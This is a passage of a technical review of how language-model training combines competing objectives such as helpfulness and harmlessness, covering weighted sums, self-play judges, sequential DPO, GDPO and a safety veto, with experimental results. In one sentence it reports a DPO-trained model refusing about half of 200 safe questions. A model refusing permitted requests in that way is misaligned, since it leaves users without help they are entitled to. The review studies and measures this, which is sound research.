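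The correction has a drawback, because texts with similar embeddings can still differ in quality. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ only in one wrong sign, and two pieces of medical advice only in the dose. In such cases the judge's high confidence is justified, and the correction weakens a signal the model should learn from.

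## What happens when a self-play judge has several criteria

The comparison game does not assume that every response has a score, but it still needs one number per comparison. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines this number as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first response, so a single table of these probabilities holds the payoffs of the whole game. If some annotators care most about helpfulness and others about safety, the mix of annotators determines how much each quality counts. If the oracle is a model, its training data and prompt determine this. In both cases, the trade-off is fixed before self-play begins.

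Suppose response A beats response B in 90% of comparisons on helpfulness, while B beats A in 80% of comparisons on harmlessness. An oracle that weights the two qualities equally prefers A 55% of the time, so the von Neumann winner always answers A. If the weight on helpfulness falls from 50% to 40%, A's overall win rate drops to 48% and the von Neumann winner always answers B. A policy that gave each response half the time would win at least 30% of comparisons on either quality against any opponent. Always answering A guarantees a win rate of only 20%, and always answering B only 10%. Self-play with either oracle doesn't lead to the mixed policy, because the game's payoff contains only the overall win rate.

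### A circle made of three consistent criteria

With three criteria, the merged preferences may not form a ranking. For example, the three judges' rankings from the previous section could each represent a criterion. From best to worst, the responses would rank A, B, C on criterion 1; B, C, A on criterion 2; and C, A, B on criterion 3. An oracle that averages the criteria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each, so the von Neumann winner again gives each response a third of the time.

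The table shows how often this policy wins against an opponent that always gives the same response. A tie counts as half a win.

| Opponent's response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| C | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The last column shows the equilibrium guarantee, which applies only to the average. If criterion 1 were safety, an opponent that always answered A would win five out of six safety comparisons.

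No policy can guarantee a win rate above one sixth on all three criteria in this example. On criterion 1, a policy's win rate against A is half its probability of answering A, so it would have to answer A every time to guarantee one half. The same holds for B on criterion 2 and for C on criterion 3. The equilibrium policy is therefore a reasonable choice, but its guarantee of one half doesn't hold on any single criterion.

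*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* has the same preference cycle, but with three human raters instead of three criteria. The payoff table is identical, so self-play trains the same policy. For raters with different tastes, winning half the time on average may be a fair compromise. That compromise is harder to accept when one criterion is safety, because a good score for style doesn't make up for dangerous advice.

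### Asking one judge for an overall verdict

The simplest way to use several criteria in self-play is to list them in the judge's prompt and ask which response is better overall. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the judge's consistency. They took 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of requirements, and generated several responses to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, then compared the responses, giving either one verdict on the whole checklist or a separate verdict on each item.

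Both kinds of verdict often produced circular preferences when many responses were compared. Separate verdicts produced fewer, and they more often left one response that beat all the others. These figures measure consistency within each checklist item and leave out conflicts between items, which a judge must still resolve when it gives an overall verdict.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on each kind of verdict, using PROSPER, a self-play method that a later section explains. With separate verdicts, PROSPER concentrates on the item where the model is weakest. The results differed by model size:

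| Training verdicts | Arena-Hard, 7B model | AlpacaEval, 7B model | Arena-Hard, 3B model | AlpacaEval, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 42.4% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| Overall | 44.2% | 38.2% | 22.9% | 7.4% |
| Separate | 49.2% | 37.6% | 26.0% | 20.9% |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the larger model did about equally well with either kind of verdict, but overall verdicts left the smaller model below its untuned score. An overall verdict is therefore sometimes good enough, but the judge then combines the criteria itself, and the developer cannot see their weights or set them exactly.

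### One objective per training round

A developer can also train on one objective at a time. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), by Lou, Zhang and colleagues, does this with DPO and adds constraints to protect what the model learned in earlier rounds. It uses a fixed dataset, but a self-play method could follow the same schedule by changing the judge's criterion between rounds. (Sequential Preference Optimization is unrelated to Swamy and colleagues' SPO.)

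The first round is ordinary DPO on the first objective, which turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second round maximises the reward for the second objective, with a limit on how far the model may move from $\pi_1$ and a minimum for the average reward on the first objective. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_2(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1\big)\big]$$

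The average is over pairs labelled for the second objective. $\phi_1$ is how much more the first round raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's, and $\phi_2$ is the same quantity for the current round. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss protects the first objective, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives plain DPO.

If the two objectives agree on a pair, $\phi_1$ is usually positive and the pair has more influence on training, whereas a conflict usually makes $\phi_1$ negative and reduces the pair's influence. For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, a pair whose responses differ by three points of first-round reward ($\beta\phi_1 = \pm 3$) starts the second round with a gradient weight of 0.57 if the objectives agree and 0.43 if they conflict, compared with 0.5 under plain DPO.

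In theory, this procedure is equivalent to a weighted sum. The ideal first-round policy is $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}$, where $r_1$ is the reward for the first objective. The ideal second-round policy is $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{(\alpha r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

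A single round of training on the reward $(1+\alpha)r_1 + r_2$ would have the same solution. With four rounds and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights from the earliest objective to the latest are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The order of the objectives should therefore make little difference, and even plain DPO, which weights them equally, should cause no forgetting.

Real training behaves very differently. Lou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, to which they had added harmless but unhelpful refusals to make the objectives conflict more. They trained on helpfulness first and then on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models gave the 7-billion-parameter model these scores for different values of $\alpha$, where higher is better:

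| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.05 changes the ideal weights only from 1:1 to 1.05:1, yet helpfulness rose by five points, so plain DPO must have ended far from its ideal solution. One likely reason is that each pair in the data has a fixed winner, so the second-round loss keeps falling as the model favours that winner more strongly, even after it has overridden what it learned in the first round. Above 0.05, $\alpha$ behaves like an ordinary weight, and each small gain in helpfulness comes with a larger loss of harmlessness.

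The forgetting also shows up as needless refusals. The model trained with plain DPO in both rounds refused 62.5% of 200 safe questions after one epoch (one pass through the data) of harmlessness training, and 46% after five. The constrained model refused none. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the constrained 7B model beat the unconstrained one about 80% of the time on helpfulness prompts but only about 41% on harmlessness prompts, so protecting helpfulness had made the model somewhat less harmless. The constrained 13B model won on both, because the unconstrained one gave extremely simple answers.

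The constraint becomes less effective with more rounds. One test used four artificial objectives that didn't conflict: each rewarded a different marker, and a response could contain all four. After four rounds, the constrained model included all four markers in 50.3% of responses, and the third marker in only 64.7%. Plain DPO included the fourth marker in 99.7% of responses, the first in 10.7%, and the second and third almost never.

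In their preprint *SPO* (2024), Lou and colleagues don't compare both orders on the same data, but they chose the order to suit each dataset. They trained on harmlessness first for the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. For the version with added refusals, they trained on helpfulness first because, they explain, starting with harmlessness could make the model overfit to it and lose linguistic diversity. On the original data, where helpfulness came last, the constrained model beat plain DPO about 76% of the time on harmlessness prompts and only 53% to 56% on helpfulness prompts. In both datasets, plain DPO mostly lost what it had learned in the first round. Order clearly matters without the constraint, but how much it matters with the constraint is untested.

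They also tried merging the labels before training. The safer response won each pair unless both were harmless, in which case the winner was chosen at random. The constrained 7B model beat the model trained on the merged labels 78% to 87% of the time on helpfulness prompts and 55% to 58% on harmlessness prompts. But the random choice discards the helpfulness labels when safety is not at stake, so a better merging rule might have narrowed the gap.

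Sequential training avoids merged labels, but $\alpha$, the order of the rounds and the length of each round then determine how the criteria are combined. These settings are harder to interpret than ordinary weights. Lou and colleagues also propose adjusting $\alpha$ during training to hold earlier rewards near a chosen threshold, which would give the developer a clearer quantity to set.

### Generating responses that win on every objective

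Some conflicts between criteria exist only because neither available response is good. If response A is safe but unhelpful and response B is helpful but unsafe, a third response might be both safer than A and more helpful than B. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIPO, a method based on this idea.

They first counted how often objectives favour different responses in the same pair. In HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for several aspects of helpfulness, this happened in 12% of pairs with three objectives, 16% with four and 18% with five. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, it happened in 54% of pairs.

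To measure the effect of such conflicts, Li and colleagues trained models on equally large subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. They used two existing methods. DPO soups trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters, while MODPO (multi-objective DPO) adds one objective's reward to the DPO loss for another. Scores fell for both methods as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, DPO soups produced models close to the untuned one. However, models trained on fewer conflicts covered a narrower range of trade-offs, so deleting the conflicting pairs would leave users less choice.

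SIPO replaces those pairs instead. It trains one DPO model per objective, then generates new responses by mixing the models' next-word predictions in different proportions. The mixed model reviews each response against every objective and rewrites it. SIPO keeps a response only if its reward, estimated from the DPO models' probabilities, is higher than both original responses' on every objective. Merged versions of these models must also rate the response higher. A final round of DPO trains each model to prefer the new response to both originals.

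Li and colleagues call these responses Pareto-optimal, although the filter only tests whether they dominate two particular alternatives. Separate reward models, which they used only for evaluation, show that responses that pass the filter don't always dominate both. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored 6% higher for correctness and 27% higher for verbosity than the better original for each objective. On BeaverTails, they were much safer, with an average harmlessness score of −0.4 compared with −11.5 for the safer originals. But their helpfulness score was 3.4, about 0.4 below that of the more helpful originals. A second round of SIPO raised the new responses' helpfulness score to 6.3.

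Even so, training on these responses improved BeaverTails scores over the baselines by an average of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. When the conflicting pairs were replaced with pairs on which the objectives agreed, SIPO brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than mixing the original models without further training. This suggests that the benefit came from resolving conflicts and not just from extra training data. SIPO therefore has little to offer on datasets where conflicts are rare.

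If one response is better on every objective, it wins whatever the weights. SIPO is the only one of these workarounds that removes the aggregation, and it does so only for pairs where it finds such a response. Some requests have none. For the question about becoming a serial killer, a safe answer can offer support or explain the law, but it cannot follow the instruction more completely than the harmful one. SIPO still averages the estimated rewards to choose between responses that pass the filter. The user also sets weights when mixing the final models, and those weights determine the trade-off for prompts where the objectives unavoidably conflict.

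### Adding more players

Two-player self-play tests a policy against one opponent at a time. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to $n$ players, each competing against all the others. They argue that real feedback comes from a mixture of annotators, criteria and reward models, which a single opponent represents poorly. In one version of their method, MNPO, all players share an oracle, and in another each player has its own.

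With a shared oracle, the theoretical update for each player is

$$\pi_i^{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x) \propto G_i(y\mid x)\; e^{\eta\, W_i(y\mid x)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the geometric mean of the other players' current policies, and $W_i$ is the response's average win rate against those players. If all the policies are the same, the formula reduces to the two-player update behind SPPO for any number of players. In practice, the opponents are earlier versions of the same model. They make training more stable, but in this version the oracle still combines the criteria into a single win probability for each comparison. In the example with three criteria, the oracle would still prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and extra opponents would not reveal which criterion favoured B.

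The version with separate oracles is closer to a multi-objective game because each player has its own reward model, which could score helpfulness, safety or conciseness. The players' win rates no longer add up to a constant, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply, as Wu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A less obvious problem is that the players influence one another in a way that brings back a sum.

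Let $\ell_i$ be the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's under player $i$'s policy, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which player $i$'s reward model favours A. If each player gives its opponents equal weights that add up to one, its loss is lowest when

$$\ell_i^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j^{(t)} + \eta\,\delta_i$$

Averaging this equation over all players shows that the mean of the $\ell_i$ changes by $\eta$ times the mean of the $\delta_i$ each round. The group as a whole therefore moves as if it were training on an equally weighted sum of the rewards.

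In an example with three players and $\eta = 1$, each policy starts out indifferent between A and B. Two reward models score A 2 points higher than B, and the third scores B 1 point higher than A. After one round, the log-ratios of A to B are 2, 2 and −1, so each policy prefers the response its own reward model scores higher. After two rounds they are 2.5, 2.5 and 1, so the third policy now prefers A even though its own reward model scores B higher. If the third reward model scored safety, its policy would now prefer the less safe response because of the other two players. Real training fits these targets only approximately and can weight opponents differently, but those weights would then set the trade-off.

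The experiments trained Gemma-2-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, for three rounds, and GPT-5-mini judged the results. In the table, INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) is an earlier self-play method that also keeps the policy near the reference model. The last three rows are the policies from a single three-player game, each named after its own reward model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
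|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
| MNPO, shared oracle | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |
| MNPO, ArmoRM | 57.63% | 50.93% | 7.52 |
| MNPO, Skywork | 56.01% | 50.34% | 7.40 |
| MNPO, Athene | 59.64% | 51.17% | 7.07 |

With a shared oracle, going from two players to three raised the AlpacaEval score from 54.34% to 57.27%, and a fourth player added only 0.15 points. Wu, Huang and colleagues also tuned the weights on earlier versions of the model, so part of the improvement may come from that tuning. With separate oracles, three-player games scored between 1.8 and 3.9 points higher than two-player games.

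These experiments are a weak test of conflicting objectives, because all three reward models score general response quality, and ArmoRM already combines several qualities into one number. Each benchmark also gives a single overall score, which doesn't show how well a policy satisfies the other players' reward models. A game with separate oracles produces one policy per player, so the developer still has to choose among them. Here the Athene policy scored highest on AlpacaEval and the ArmoRM policy on MT-Bench, while the shared-oracle model beat all three separate-oracle policies on Arena-Hard.

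## What is lost, and what is not, when objectives are summed

Most of the workarounds in the previous section still used a weighted sum in some form. This matters only if summing loses something a developer needs. Critics argue that a sum can miss some compromises between objectives, and they also object to the training signal it produces and to the weights themselves.

### A compromise that no weights select

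Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which a judge scores from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Response P scores (10, 0), Q scores (0, 10) and R scores (4, 4). (These are not the models P, Q and R from the first section.) With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, P's total is $10w$, Q's is $10(1-w)$ and R's is always 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so P or Q always has a total of 5 or more. R therefore never has the highest total, although neither P nor Q dominates it.

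A weighted sum can select a compromise only if it lies beyond the straight line joining the two extremes. R, at (4, 4), falls short of that line, so no weighting selects it. If R scored (6, 6), any weight on helpfulness between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it satisfies two groups of clients, even if no mineral prices would make it the most valuable of the three. An owner with this preference isn't choosing by the minerals' total value.

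The usual reply is that a policy may randomise. A policy that answers P half the time and Q half the time has average scores of (5, 5), which beats R on both objectives. In general, weighted sums find the extreme policies, and mixtures of neighbouring extremes fill the gaps between them. Roijers and colleagues conclude from this that a developer who wants a policy for every possible trade-off needs the full Pareto front only if the policies must be deterministic and the rule for combining the objectives may be nonlinear. Otherwise, the policies that weighted sums can find are enough.

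But the randomised policy never produces a (5, 5) answer. Half its responses are very helpful but harmful, and the other half are harmless but useless. If a response is only as good as its weaker score, P and Q are each worth 0, so the randomised policy has an expected value of 0, while R is worth 4.

### Scoring the average and averaging the scores

The two sides of this argument apply the same scoring rule at different times. Let $u$ be the rule that turns a pair of scores $\mathbf{r}(y)$ into one number, here the smaller of the two. Roijers and colleagues distinguish

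$$\underbrace{u\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\mathbf{r}(y)]\big)}_{\text{scalarised expected return}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(\mathbf{r}(y))\big]}_{\text{expected scalarised return}}$$

The left expression averages the scores and then applies the rule, which gives 5 for the randomised policy and 4 for R. The right expression applies the rule to each response and then averages, which gives 0 and 4. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two expressions are equal, so a developer who uses only weighted sums never has to choose between them.

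Roijers and colleagues' example multiplies the two scores. One action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other always leads to (1, 1). Without discounting, the risky action has average scores of (1.5, 1.5) and a product of 2.25, compared with 1 for the safe action, but each of its possible outcomes has a product of zero. They recommend averaging each score across runs before combining them when one user benefits from many runs, because the gains accumulate. When each run serves a different person, they recommend combining the scores within each run before averaging. Their example of the second case is medical treatment, where a policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient neither, may look excellent on average, but each patient is treated only once.

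Most conversations with a language model resemble the medical case. A person who asks a question usually reads one answer, and another user's safer answer doesn't make up for a harmful one. Evaluations usually report average helpfulness and average harmlessness separately, which obscures this and would rank the randomised policy above one that always answers R. To capture the difference, they would have to report how often the same response does well on both.

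The example is an objection to adding scores, but another way of combining them into one number may avoid the problem. For single responses, the developer can use the smaller score as the reward, so that P and Q earn 0 and R earns 4. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will then favour R.

Conversations with several turns make this harder. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third possibility, which is to apply the rule at every step and add up the results, as ordinary reinforcement learning does by default. If one turn scores (0, 3) and the next scores (3, 0), the conversation's total is (3, 3), and the smaller score is 3. Taking the smaller score at each turn gives 0 both times, so the total is 0.

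The best next turn can also depend on the earlier ones, as another example from Roijers and colleagues shows. Suppose the goal is to maximise the smaller of two objectives' totals, and a model can choose between a response worth (4, 4) and one worth (0, 5). If the conversation has earned (3, 3) so far, the first response is better because it brings the totals to (7, 7) rather than (3, 8). If it has earned (5, 0), the second is better because it brings them to (5, 5) rather than (9, 4). The reward must therefore depend on the whole conversation, not just the final turn.

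### When weighted sums reach the whole front

Geometry also supports weighted sums. Let $\mathbf{J}(\pi)$ be the vector of a policy's average scores, and let $\mathcal{J}$ be the set of vectors that some policy can achieve. The set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In that case, the supporting-hyperplane theorem guarantees that for every Pareto optimal vector $\mathbf{J}^*$ there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, adding up to one, such that

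$$\sum_i \lambda_i J_i^* \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i J_i \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{J}\in\mathcal{J}$$

With two objectives, we can plot the achievable set on a graph. A Pareto optimal point lies on the edge of the set, and if the set is convex, we can draw a straight line through that point without cutting through the set. The slope of the line gives the weights. If the policy must be deterministic, the achievable set in the example is just three separate points, and R lies below the line joining the other two, so no choice of weights gives R the highest weighted sum.

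Randomising makes the set convex, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights that make a policy optimal make it the only optimum. With equal weights, the balanced mixture of P and Q, which scores (5, 5), has a weighted total of 5, but so do P alone, Q alone and every other mixture of the two. Maximising the total therefore doesn't favour the balanced mixture. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.51, the best policy always answers P.

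The KL penalty breaks these ties. For each set of weights, the penalised objective has exactly one best policy, given by the formula in the first section. With a uniform reference model, equal weights and a penalty strength of $\beta = 5$, P and Q each have a weighted reward of 5 and R has 4, so

$$\pi^*(P) = \pi^*(Q) = \frac{e^{5/5}}{2e^{5/5}+e^{4/5}} \approx 0.355, \qquad \pi^*(R) = \frac{e^{4/5}}{2e^{5/5}+e^{4/5}} \approx 0.290$$

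Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.6 changes the probabilities to about 0.427 for P and 0.286 each for Q and R. The policy now changes gradually as the weights change.

R appears in this policy only because the penalty keeps the model near a reference that already answered R a third of the time. No choice of weights or penalty strength raises R's share above a third. With equal weights, its share is 16% at $\beta = 1$ and about 1 in 44,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The KL penalty makes the policy change more smoothly as the weights change, but the weighted sum still doesn't favour balanced answers. If the reward were the smaller of the two scores instead, R's share would be 53% at $\beta = 5$ and 96% at $\beta = 1$.

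Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, apply the theorem to language models. They prove that weighted sums recover the entire Pareto front if the model can represent every distribution over responses and training finds the best policy for every set of weights. Their proof randomises between two policies and treats the mixture's scores as the average of the originals', which is exact for expected rewards. The conclusion still holds with a KL penalty, because the mixture's divergence from the reference is at most the average of the two policies' divergences, so the mixture scores at least the average. For DPO losses, it is easier to average the two policies' log-probabilities, since the loss is convex in the differences between responses' log-probabilities. *It's a matter of timescale* mentions that adding concave terms to the rewards can also fill the gaps, and credits the method to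 Lu and colleagues. The KL penalty works in much the same way.

Zhong and colleagues describe their two assumptions as easy to satisfy, but their experiment casts doubt on the second. They compared their method, which trains one model for all weights, with 11 models trained separately for different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The single model produced the better front. If each separate model had reached the best policy for its weights, no other model could have beaten it on that weighted sum, so at least some of them must not have reached it. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what the single model learned about one objective may have helped it with the other.

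They also tried a *Tchebycheff* objective, which can reach points that weighted sums miss. It maximises

$$\min_i \lambda_i\,(J_i(\pi) - z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is an ideal score that no policy exceeds, so the largest weighted shortfall determines the result. In two DPO experiments, they measured each front by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that the front dominates. Weighted sums gave 0.322 and 0.337, and the Tchebycheff objective gave 0.317 and 0.334. If weighted sums had been missing large parts of the front, the Tchebycheff objective should have done better.

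This comparison does not show whether individual answers are balanced, because both objectives use averages over many responses. In the example with ideal scores of 10, equal weights and no KL penalty, the Tchebycheff objective would also rank the coin flip between P and Q above R. A nonlinear rule can rank R higher only if the developer applies it to each response.

### How group normalisation hides a second success

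The next objection concerns training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each response against others to the same prompt. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, or *rollouts*. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and compute each response's *advantage*:

$$A^{(j)} = \frac{r_{\text{sum}}^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{sum}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{sum}})}, \qquad r_{\text{sum}}^{(j)} = r_1^{(j)} + \dots + r_n^{(j)}$$

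The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of one) in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative advantage. There is a limit on how far one update can go. GRPO takes its baseline from the group, so it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show how normalising summed rewards can lose information. Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two responses per prompt, one of which earns nothing. The advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether the other response earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap and leaves only the order.

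Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. The table compares the two methods, with each response's two rewards in brackets.

| Weaker response | Stronger response | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | ±0.7071 | ±0.7071 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | ±0.7071 | ±1.4142 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | ±0.7071 | ±0.7071 |
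| (1, 0) | (0, 1) (a tie) | 0 | 0 |

GDPO then normalises the advantages again across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

The last row shows that GDPO still sums the advantages. When each response wins a different reward, the two advantages cancel, as the equal and opposite gradients did for the serial-killer pair. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO can distinguish responses with equal totals, but with equal weights it can't do so in their own example. The rewards of the three responses are (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each normalised reward is the negative of the other and they add up to zero for all three responses.

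*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1, in a study of image captioning. Under GRPO, a caption that scores 0.9 for precision and 0.1 for coverage has the same advantage as one that scores 0.5 for both, whatever the other captions in the group score. Under GDPO, the two advantages generally differ. The equality under GRPO follows from summing the scores with equal weights, although Ye and colleagues treat it as a defect. If the developer values a point of precision as much as a point of coverage, the two captions are equally good and training should treat them equally.

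GDPO separates them by changing the weights. We can write its advantage before the batch step as

$$A^{(j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\left(r_k^{(j)} - \mu_k\right)$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. The effective weight on each reward is therefore $w_k/\sigma_k$, which is different for every prompt and rises when the responses differ little on that reward. This removes one real problem, which is that a reward with a wide range can drown out one with a narrow range. It also means that the developer's weights no longer set a fixed rate of exchange between objectives.

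### What separate normalisation improved

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model has to call external software in a set format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and averaged the results over five runs:

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
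|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untuned | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untuned | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The version without division subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It gives different advantages to one success and two (±0.5 and ±1), yet the model never learned the format, possibly because the correctness reward has a much wider range. If so, GDPO helped here mainly by putting the two rewards on the same scale, and the extra distinctions between responses mattered less.

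A second test trained three models on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, the models had the following accuracy, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets:

| Model | Untuned | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
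| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

All three models were less accurate on AIME than their untuned versions, but they lost less accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO and produced fewer overlong answers. For the smallest model, accuracy during training began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had higher accuracy in ten comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie, so Liu and colleagues' statement that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is slightly too strong. However, GRPO never led by more than 0.9 points, and GDPO had a lower share of overlong answers in all 15 comparisons.

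On programming problems with three rewards, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was mostly in the secondary objectives. The rewards were for passing tests, running without errors, and producing a fully correct program within the length limit. GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 percentage points of GRPO's on all four benchmarks, but its answers exceeded the length limit 2.7 to 4.1 points less often, and its programs failed to run 0.7 to 2 points less often.

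These gains are useful and come from a small change, but the developer still ends up with one number per response. The experiments show that training on a badly scaled sum works less well than training on a well-scaled one, but they don't compare GDPO with a method that avoids summing.

### When good scores pay for a safety violation

A better-scaled sum still allows one objective to compensate for another. Suppose one of two responses is helpful and well written but breaks a safety rule, while the other is safe but neither helpful nor well written. Under GDPO with equal weights, the unsafe response gets 0.7071 for each of its two successes and −0.7071 for the violation. These add up to a positive advantage, so training makes the unsafe response more likely.

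Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, argue that safety failures must never be open to this kind of trade. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk to people with dementia, using a second model to simulate the patients. Their method, T²-GRPO, ranks the conversations in a group on each performance reward and adds up the ranks. It also rewards each turn that reduces the patient's distress or resistance. A separate judge checks every conversation for dangerous advice or coercion, and the result overrides everything else:

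$$A = \begin{cases} A^{\text{perf}} & \text{if the conversation is safe} \\ -\lambda & \text{if it contains a violation}\end{cases}$$

Here $A^{\text{perf}}$ is the advantage from the performance rewards, and $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty. An unsafe conversation has a negative advantage however well it does otherwise.

A large weight on safety can have the same effect if rewards have a limited range and nobody normalises them, because a large enough penalty then outweighs everything else. With normalisation, the size of the penalty depends on the rest of the group. If one response in a group of 16 contains a violation, its normalised safety score is −3.75. If eight do, each scores −0.97, and if 15 do, each scores only −0.25. The penalty for each violation therefore shrinks as violations become more common, whereas a fixed $-\lambda$ does not. In the last case, the safe response scores 3.75,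 so training still favours it, but a modest gain on other rewards can offset the penalty for the unsafe ones.

Song and colleagues compared their model with others that they trained from the same starting point. A judge from a different model family scored the quality of care from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Quality of care | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
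| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto only | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the improvement in safety. On its own, it slightly lowered the quality of care, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more cautious policy. When it was combined with the other two changes, there was no measurable loss of quality. The test set has only 200 scenarios, though, so small differences such as 2.8% versus 2.1% mean little. The patients were also simulated, and a language model labelled the violations.

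Song and colleagues also claim that an unsafe conversation always gets a lower advantage than any safe one in its group, but this holds only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5. Their performance advantage adds up five ranks that each run from −1 to 1, so a safe but otherwise terrible turn can have an advantage of −5. With a large enough $\lambda$, the veto guarantees this ordering, which no sum with moderate weights can do, and still gives the optimiser a single number.

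### Weights that don't do what they say

The third complaint is that weights are hard to choose. Roijers and colleagues point out that setting them in advance forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. A city planner may be unable to say how many minutes of travel time a beautiful view is worth but may easily choose between two finished railway plans. A committee whose members have different priorities may not even have a single set of weights to state.

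Pooling labels can hide this disagreement. Zhong and colleagues consider annotators who agree about each objective but weight the objectives differently. In their analysis, training on the pooled labels amounts to using the average of the annotators' weights. If half of the labels come from someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and half from someone who gives it 0.1, the model is trained with a weight of 0.5, which neither annotator holds.

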